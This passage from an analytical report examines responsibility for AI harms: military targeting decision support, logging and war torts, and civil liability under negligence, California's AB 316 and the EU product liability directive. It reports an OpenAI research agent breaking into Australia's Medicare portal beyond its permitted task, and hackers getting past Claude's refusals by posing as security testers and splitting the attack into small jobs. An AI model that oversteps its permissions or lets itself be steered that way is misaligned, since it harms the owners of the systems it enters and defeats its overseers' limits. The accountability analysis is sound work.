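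Others thought the report was too mild. According to The Intercept (2026), a former head of harm assessments at the centre called it a "whitewash". Just Security interpreted the findings as showing that the Pentagon was breaking its own policy and federal law. The inspector general did not examine Minab or AI, so the report can't establish that the cuts caused the strike, but it helps explain why answers are so scarce. On the day the report became public, the top commander for the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned database could have helped it do so.

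Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that the department has since considered restoring part of the programme. Top commanders had unanimously advised Hegseth in 2025 to keep the programme intact.

### Logs that allow reconstruction

The easiest remedy is to record how each target was approved. A useful log would contain the date and source of every piece of intelligence, the software's version and recommendation, the evidence the reviewer opened, and the name of the person who approved the strike. One line in such a log would have been enough to settle the question about al-Rawi. The agency that supplies satellite imagery already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, so the military could require that notice to stay attached to the target file.

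Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the September hearing that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The law that mandates those reports doesn't currently require this. The change would be easy to make, but the Pentagon could comply only if it had kept records of AI involvement.

A log can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. In the clinic example, the software would record to the second that the analyst spent two minutes and opened no images, but the log might omit the commander's demand for 300 targets and the buyer's decision to do without the warning. To be fair to the analyst, the log has to include orders about pace and staffing, and the decisions made when the army bought the system.

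Logs don't help the public if the military can keep its findings to itself. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. Since the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, those 30 days might not begin for a long time. A deadline on a fixed date would be harder to avoid.

### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that a commander sign an advance control directive before an autonomous weapon operates beyond human supervision. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can decide in advance which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A directive would describe the weapon and the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and the records it must keep. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer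 is responsible for from the behaviour the commander authorised.

Commanders would sign the directive after a long preparation. They would rehearse missions in simulation, slowing down a cyber weapon that acts too fast to follow and speeding up an underwater drone whose patrol takes weeks. They would also have legal and technical experts to consult. As with a patient's consent, a directive signed on misleading or incomplete information would carry less weight. This preparation partly restores the conditions for responsibility, because it gives the commander time to learn what may happen and a real opportunity to refuse.

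Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because real illnesses rarely follow the plan. Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that its preferences won't change. But a machine that follows its directive can still do harm if the targeted building has become a clinic since the commander signed the directive.

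The proposal is untested and concerns autonomous weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets to people. A version for decision-support systems might forbid strikes on any fixed target unless a named person has examined a recent image of it. Such a rule could have exposed the error at Minab if the commander had followed it while preparing 1,000 targets. If the commander had waived it, the waiver would at least have shown who accepted the risk.

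### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, would separate compensation from blame. In 2016 she proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons, and *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to civilian harm in war more generally. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone has to pay. Under her proposal, states would pay for the harm their attacks caused to civilians, even when the attacks were lawful, and victims would not have to prove that any individual was at fault.

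This would address several of the problems above. Al-Rawi's family would need to show that an American strike killed him and that he was a civilian, but it wouldn't matter whether AI had chosen the target. The clinic's patients could claim even if the army had taken every feasible precaution. Victims could also claim when there was a true responsibility gap.

Payments might also encourage states to take more care, if they were large enough. Suppose a proper check costs $2,000 a target in staff time and delay, and reduces the chance of a wrongful strike from 1% to 0.2%. Counting only money, the check is worthwhile when the state would pay more than

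$$\frac{\$2{,}000}{0.01-0.002} = \$250{,}000$$

for each wrongful strike. At $10,000 a strike, skipping the check would be far cheaper. A rich country at war might ignore even the larger sum.

Crootof intends war torts to operate alongside the law on war crimes. If payment replaced prosecution, the objection that it turns deaths into an ordinary expense would be serious. Verifying claims from a war zone would take a lot of work, especially if both sides had bombed the same street. The larger obstacle is political, because the states that carry out the most air strikes would pay the most and have the least reason to agree. A government could start on its own by paying families such as al-Rawi's whenever it has already accepted that it killed a civilian.

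## Who is liable when someone misuses an AI tool

Al-Rawi's family had little prospect of suing a foreign military, but people harmed by AI in civilian life can usually sue in an ordinary court. They have difficulty working out whom to sue. A fraud may involve a criminal, a company that put the AI tool into service (the deployer) and another company that built the model. The criminal has often disappeared, and whether either company owes the victim anything depends on what went wrong.

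### Misuse, careless deployment and unauthorised action

People often say that an AI system "went rogue," which could mean that a user used a working tool to cause harm, that a deployer set the tool up carelessly, or that an agent did something it wasn't permitted to do.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers misusing Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state, without presenting the evidence. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

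Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers deceived it. They claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The hackers had something close to positive control over the most consequential steps, so they are clearly responsible for the break-ins.

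Air Canada's chatbot is a good example of careless deployment, because the airline let it advise customers without making sure that the advice was right. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, recounts how the chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before the flight. When he asked for the money, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. Nobody had misused the chatbot, and it had not exceeded its permissions.

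In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, but nobody had asked or permitted it to break in.

| | Misuse | Careless deployment | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | GTG-1002 | Air Canada's chatbot | The Medicare portal |
| Did a person intend the harmful act? | Yes, the user | No | No |
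| Where to look first for fault | The user, then the developer's safeguards | The deployer's settings and testing | The limits and monitoring set by whoever ran the agent |

These can overlap. A fraudster may succeed only because a deployer switched off a safeguard, and then both of them are at fault.

### The Medicare portal

The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual public safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then used the Medicare portal's public interface, without an account or password, to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

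Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the incident could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The hacking group GTG-1002 had already used Claude against government agencies, so the Australian case was new in that no person had chosen the target.

The documents that the Australian government later released to parliament show how slowly the news travelled.

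| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the incident after searching billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
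| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach, and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The government then took nine days to inform the Prime Minister. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

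Before its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). In September, ministers had described an OpenAI agent's visits to three other sites as apparently normal (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Kwon apologised at the inquiry and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

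The agent apparently broke no current Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hacking laws generally require a person who knows the access is unauthorised, and apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about this break-in at the time.

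In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It will require companies to report such breaches, with some protection from penalties for those that report on time. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI model. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty if someone bribes on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. Such an offence would have suited the Medicare case, because prosecutors could have examined OpenAI's precautions without finding an employee who intended the break-in.

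### What a negligence claim has to prove

Criminal law punishes the wrongdoer, but a victim who wants compensation usually has to bring a civil claim. The most common kind is negligence, which requires the victim to prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty to take care, the defendant breached that duty by being careless, they suffered damage that the law recognises, and the breach caused it. Moffatt won on this basis because the tribunal found that Air Canada owed him a duty as its customer, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused him to lose money by relying on it.

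American judges sometimes test for carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. If the precaution costs $B$ and would reduce the chance of a loss $L$ by $p$, failing to take it is careless when

$$B < pL$$

Suppose a voice-cloning company could check its customers' identities for $200,000 a year. If the checks would prevent 50 frauds a year averaging $20,000 each, they would save victims $1 million, and the company looks careless if it skips them. If they would prevent only five, they would save $100,000, and a court following this test would probably excuse the company for skipping them.

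Causation is the hardest part to prove when a criminal is involved. The victim first has to show that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness. Even then, the company can argue that the criminal's free choice broke the chain between its mistake and the harm. Courts often accept this argument, but usually not when the crime was the danger the company should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can still be liable for the next one.

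Some kinds of misuse are now plainly foreseeable to AI developers. Anthropic reported in August 2025, before it detected GTG-1002, that criminals were using Claude Code. A catalogue entry for its September 2026 report on misuse has 37 labels for separate groups or operations. A hacking victim could cite such reports to show that the company knew about the danger.

The victim would still have to prove carelessness. Anthropic could answer that it had trained Claude to refuse, monitored how people used it, and banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them over ten days. A developer with no safeguards would have a much weaker defense. If victims can use public misuse reports as evidence, companies might be tempted to publish less, although a company can also be negligent for failing to look for an obvious danger.

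Fraud victims face a further problem because courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Courts make exceptions for people who relied on bad advice, as Moffatt did, but these may not cover a stranger whose savings were stolen.

### What California's AB 316 changes

AI makes it harder to judge what harm was foreseeable, even when no criminal is involved. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle with harm that neither developers nor deployers could foresee. This is the civilian version of the responsibility gap.

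The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) deals with part of the problem. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026. In California, the law would therefore bar Air Canada's argument about its chatbot.

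Under the law, defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. Industry groups had feared that an earlier version would exclude such evidence, but the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the state Senate, notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can present it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had found no defendant who had succeeded by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. No court appears to have applied the law yet.

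AB 316 is most useful when an agent exceeds its permission. If an agent like the one in the Medicare case harmed a Californian, its owner could not avoid liability by saying that the agent had decided to break in. The victim would still have to show that better limits or monitoring would have prevented the harm. AB 316 is much less useful when a person misuses a tool, because the company can still blame that person.

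### Product liability and the new European directive

Strict liability means a defendant must pay even if it took reasonable care. The law often applies it to dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, where the victim mainly has to show that the activity caused the harm. European product liability also requires no proof of carelessness, but the victim must show that the product was defective. The difference matters for misuse because a tool that does exactly what a criminal wants may not be defective.

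The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording left products launched on 9 December under neither law, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed that gap in May 2026. The old law will continue to govern earlier models, although an update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules. Courts have had no time to decide cases under the directive because its starting date is so recent.

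The directive treats an AI developer as a manufacturer, even if customers only reach the model over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it does. Several rules help victims who can't see inside the system:

- If the victim's claim is plausible, the court can make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
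- If the case is too technically complex to prove in the normal way, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.
- If the law requires a product to keep logs and it can't, the court presumes a defect.

The company can rebut each presumption with evidence. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove that defence in some cases. It can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

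The kinds of harm covered are much more limited. Only individuals can claim, not companies or government agencies, and the harm must be death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used for work are largely excluded. According to the European Union directive's preamble, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves.

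As a result, the directive would not have helped the direct victims in any of the three cases above, even if they had happened in Europe after it took effect. GTG-1002 attacked organisations, Services Australia is an agency, and Moffatt lost only money. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a health charity's chatbot that gave dieting tips to someone with anorexia. The directive would be more useful in a case like that if the advice had made the person ill.

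In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims with negligence claims, which can cover more kinds of loss. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 EU countries.

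### The first American cases

American courts are testing similar ideas without a new statute. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and American product liability generally doesn't apply to services. But in 2025 a federal court in Florida let a similar case against Character Technologies go ahead, treating its chatbot as a product because the complaint was about specific design features.

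American companies may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish. Plaintiffs' lawyers try to get around this protection by challenging a product's design instead of its content. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how this strategy succeeded against Meta in two verdicts in March 2026, one of which awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

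Most of these cases concern harm to the user. A lawsuit against OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to misuse, because it was brought on behalf of a victim rather than the user. It could show how far American courts will hold developers responsible for users' crimes.

### One fraud under each rule

Suppose a fraudster pays for an AI calling service and uploads a recording of a man's voice. The service's agent phones the man's mother, Elena Rossi, imitates him, and says he needs money after a car accident. She transfers €40,000. The model's developer had told the calling service to confirm that people consent before it clones their voices, but the service had skipped this check so that it could sign up customers faster.

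| Rule | Who might pay | What Rossi has to prove | If nobody can find the fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The fraudster | He deceived her and she lost money | She gets nothing |
| Negligence | The calling service, possibly the developer | Carelessness, foreseeable misuse, and a right to claim for financial loss | She can still sue the companies |
| EU product liability | Nobody, for the stolen money alone | No proof would be enough | It makes no difference |
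| A broad strict liability law | The developer or its insurer | The model caused her loss | The developer still pays |

Rossi's best claim under existing law is probably against the calling service. It knew about a precaution against this kind of fraud and chose not to take it, so it would struggle to argue that the fraud was unforeseeable. The developer has a better defence because it told the service what to do, although a court might ask why it did not enforce the rule in software. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have made it easier for Rossi to link either company's carelessness to the call. In California, AB 316 would stop the companies from claiming that the agent lied on its own.

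If the fraudster can't be found, how much Rossi recovers depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose a court assigns him 60% of the fault, the service 30% and the developer 10%. If each defendant pays only its own share, Rossi gets €16,000 from the two companies and loses the other €24,000. If the defendants are jointly liable, she can collect the whole €40,000 from the service, which then has to try to recover the others' shares from them.

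The EU directive could help Rossi if the fraud made her ill. If a doctor diagnosed depression, she could claim for her treatment and lost income, though still not for the stolen money. The directive doesn't let a company reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed to the harm, so the fraudster's crime would not be a defence if the service was defective.

It is less clear whether the tool was defective. The directive requires courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use", and the preamble extends this to some misuse. However, the preamble's examples are a distracted machine operator and the behaviour of children, and a passage about obvious malfunctions refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The directive deals more clearly with a hacker who exploits a weakness in someone else's product than with a customer who uses a product to commit a crime.

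The position changes again if the fraudster downloads a model whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computer. There would then be no calling service to sue, no account to ban and no company log of the call. Rossi would have to show that publishing the model was careless, which is hard if the model has many ordinary uses. Under a strict liability law, she would still need to find out which model made the call, and the fraudster may have deleted it.

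The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a free, open-source model into a paid product can still be liable for the model's defects. So can someone who substantially modifies a model, for example by removing its safeguards, and sells it. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away model weights to attract paying customers, because the release could count as part of its business.

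### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the training and release of the most dangerous AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the resulting harm without proof of carelessness. In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the company skipped some known precaution. A developer that took them all would owe nothing, even if they were inadequate and it should have waited or invented better ones. Strict liability would give developers a reason to consider those options too.

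However, a company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the company's expected loss by only $25 million, so the company has little financial reason to adopt it.

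Compulsory insurance is one answer. If an insurer had to cover the full amount, the yearly premium would be at least $1 billion, and the safeguard would roughly halve it. The insurer would also have its own reasons to inspect the company. But no insurer could pay $100 billion alone, and insurers have few past losses to help them estimate the risk. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Since 1957 the United States has required reactor operators to have financial cover while limiting their total liability, and operators now also share large losses through a common pool.

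For harm too large to insure, Weil proposes extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If $U$ is the harm that nobody could pay for, and the smaller incidents are $r$ times as likely as the catastrophe, each smaller incident would carry an additional penalty of

$$\frac{U}{r}$$

If a catastrophe caused $95 billion in damage beyond what the company could pay, and there were 1,000 smaller incidents for every catastrophe, the penalty would be $95 million per incident. The developer would then bear the cost of the catastrophe before it happened. This would require a change in American law, which normally uses punitive damages to punish malice or recklessness. More importantly, nobody knows the right value of $r$, the ratio of smaller incidents to catastrophes. If it were 100 instead of 1,000, the penalty would be $950 million.

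Critics worry that strict liability would keep useful AI off the market. Suppose a model costs a company €60 million to run, and customers pay €100 million for it and get €400 million of value. Misuse causes €80 million of harm. Society gains €260 million overall, but the company would lose €40 million if it had to pay for all the harm, and might withdraw the model. It could raise its prices instead if enough customers would pay, but a developer that gives its model away has no revenue to pay claims from.

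Open models are the hardest case for liability. Researchers and small companies can study and adapt them without permission from a large laboratory, and users can run them without sending private information to anyone. Strict liability for every later misuse would probably stop many developers from publishing weights. But developers can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it, so a review before release makes more sense than compensation afterwards. Australia's plans include compulsory assessment of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

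A sensible compromise would keep negligence for ordinary models and apply strict liability, with compulsory insurance, only to models above a set level of dangerous capability. This would not help Rossi, since an ordinary voice model would fall below that level. For victims like her, a simpler remedy may be to make banks and payment companies bear the loss. Since October 2024, Britain has required them to refund most victims of such transfers, up to £85,000, whichever tool the fraudster used.

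Another compromise is to reward developers for outside checks. California's SB 813, as introduced, offered certified developers a legal defence. The governor has since signed a version of the bill, which the California Senate describes as a voluntary system of independent assessments that takes effect on 1 January. A legal defence for certified developers would make liability more predictable, but victims would bear the loss whenever a certified model turned out to be dangerous.

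### Logs, identity and privacy

Rossi can sue the calling service only if she can show that its software made the call. An investigator would start with the phone records, find the service, and ask it which account made the call and who paid for it. This tracing fails if the service kept no logs or let the fraudster sign up under a false name. For AI agents, the logs also need to record what the person asked for and what the agent did, because otherwise a court can't distinguish a user's order from an agent's unauthorised act.

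Without logs, the Medicare break-in might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI found it in old records up to 54 days later, so a company that deleted its test logs after 30 days could have missed it. Searching such records is expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Sydney hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. By the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Live monitoring is quicker. Kwon said live monitoring had let the company alert New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

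Logs of a company's own tests contain little about the public, so there is a good case for keeping them for years. Storing customers' conversations is riskier, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and anything a company stores can leak or end up in the hands of a government. After the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic ran its own search for similar break-ins in Australia and reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts", KBC reports. The search may have been justified, but it shows how much a developer can read.

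Automatic searches for criminals would also flag many innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 fraudsters and about 100,000 innocent users. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be guilty, so a company should not ban or report anyone based on a flag alone.

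Checking users' identities would deter casual fraud and give victims someone to sue, but a professional criminal can buy a stolen passport or use someone else's account. GTG-1002's hackers lied about their employer. Honest users would bear most of the burden, especially people who lack official documents or have reason to fear their government.

The requirements could depend on the danger. Someone asking for help with an essay wouldn't need to prove who they are, but a customer who wants to clone voices and make thousands of calls could reasonably be required to. The service could keep names separate from activity logs and join them only under a court order. It would also have to decide how long to keep both. Under the EU directive, victims have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A service that deletes everything after a month protects its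 users' privacy but may leave a victim like Rossi with nothing to show a court.
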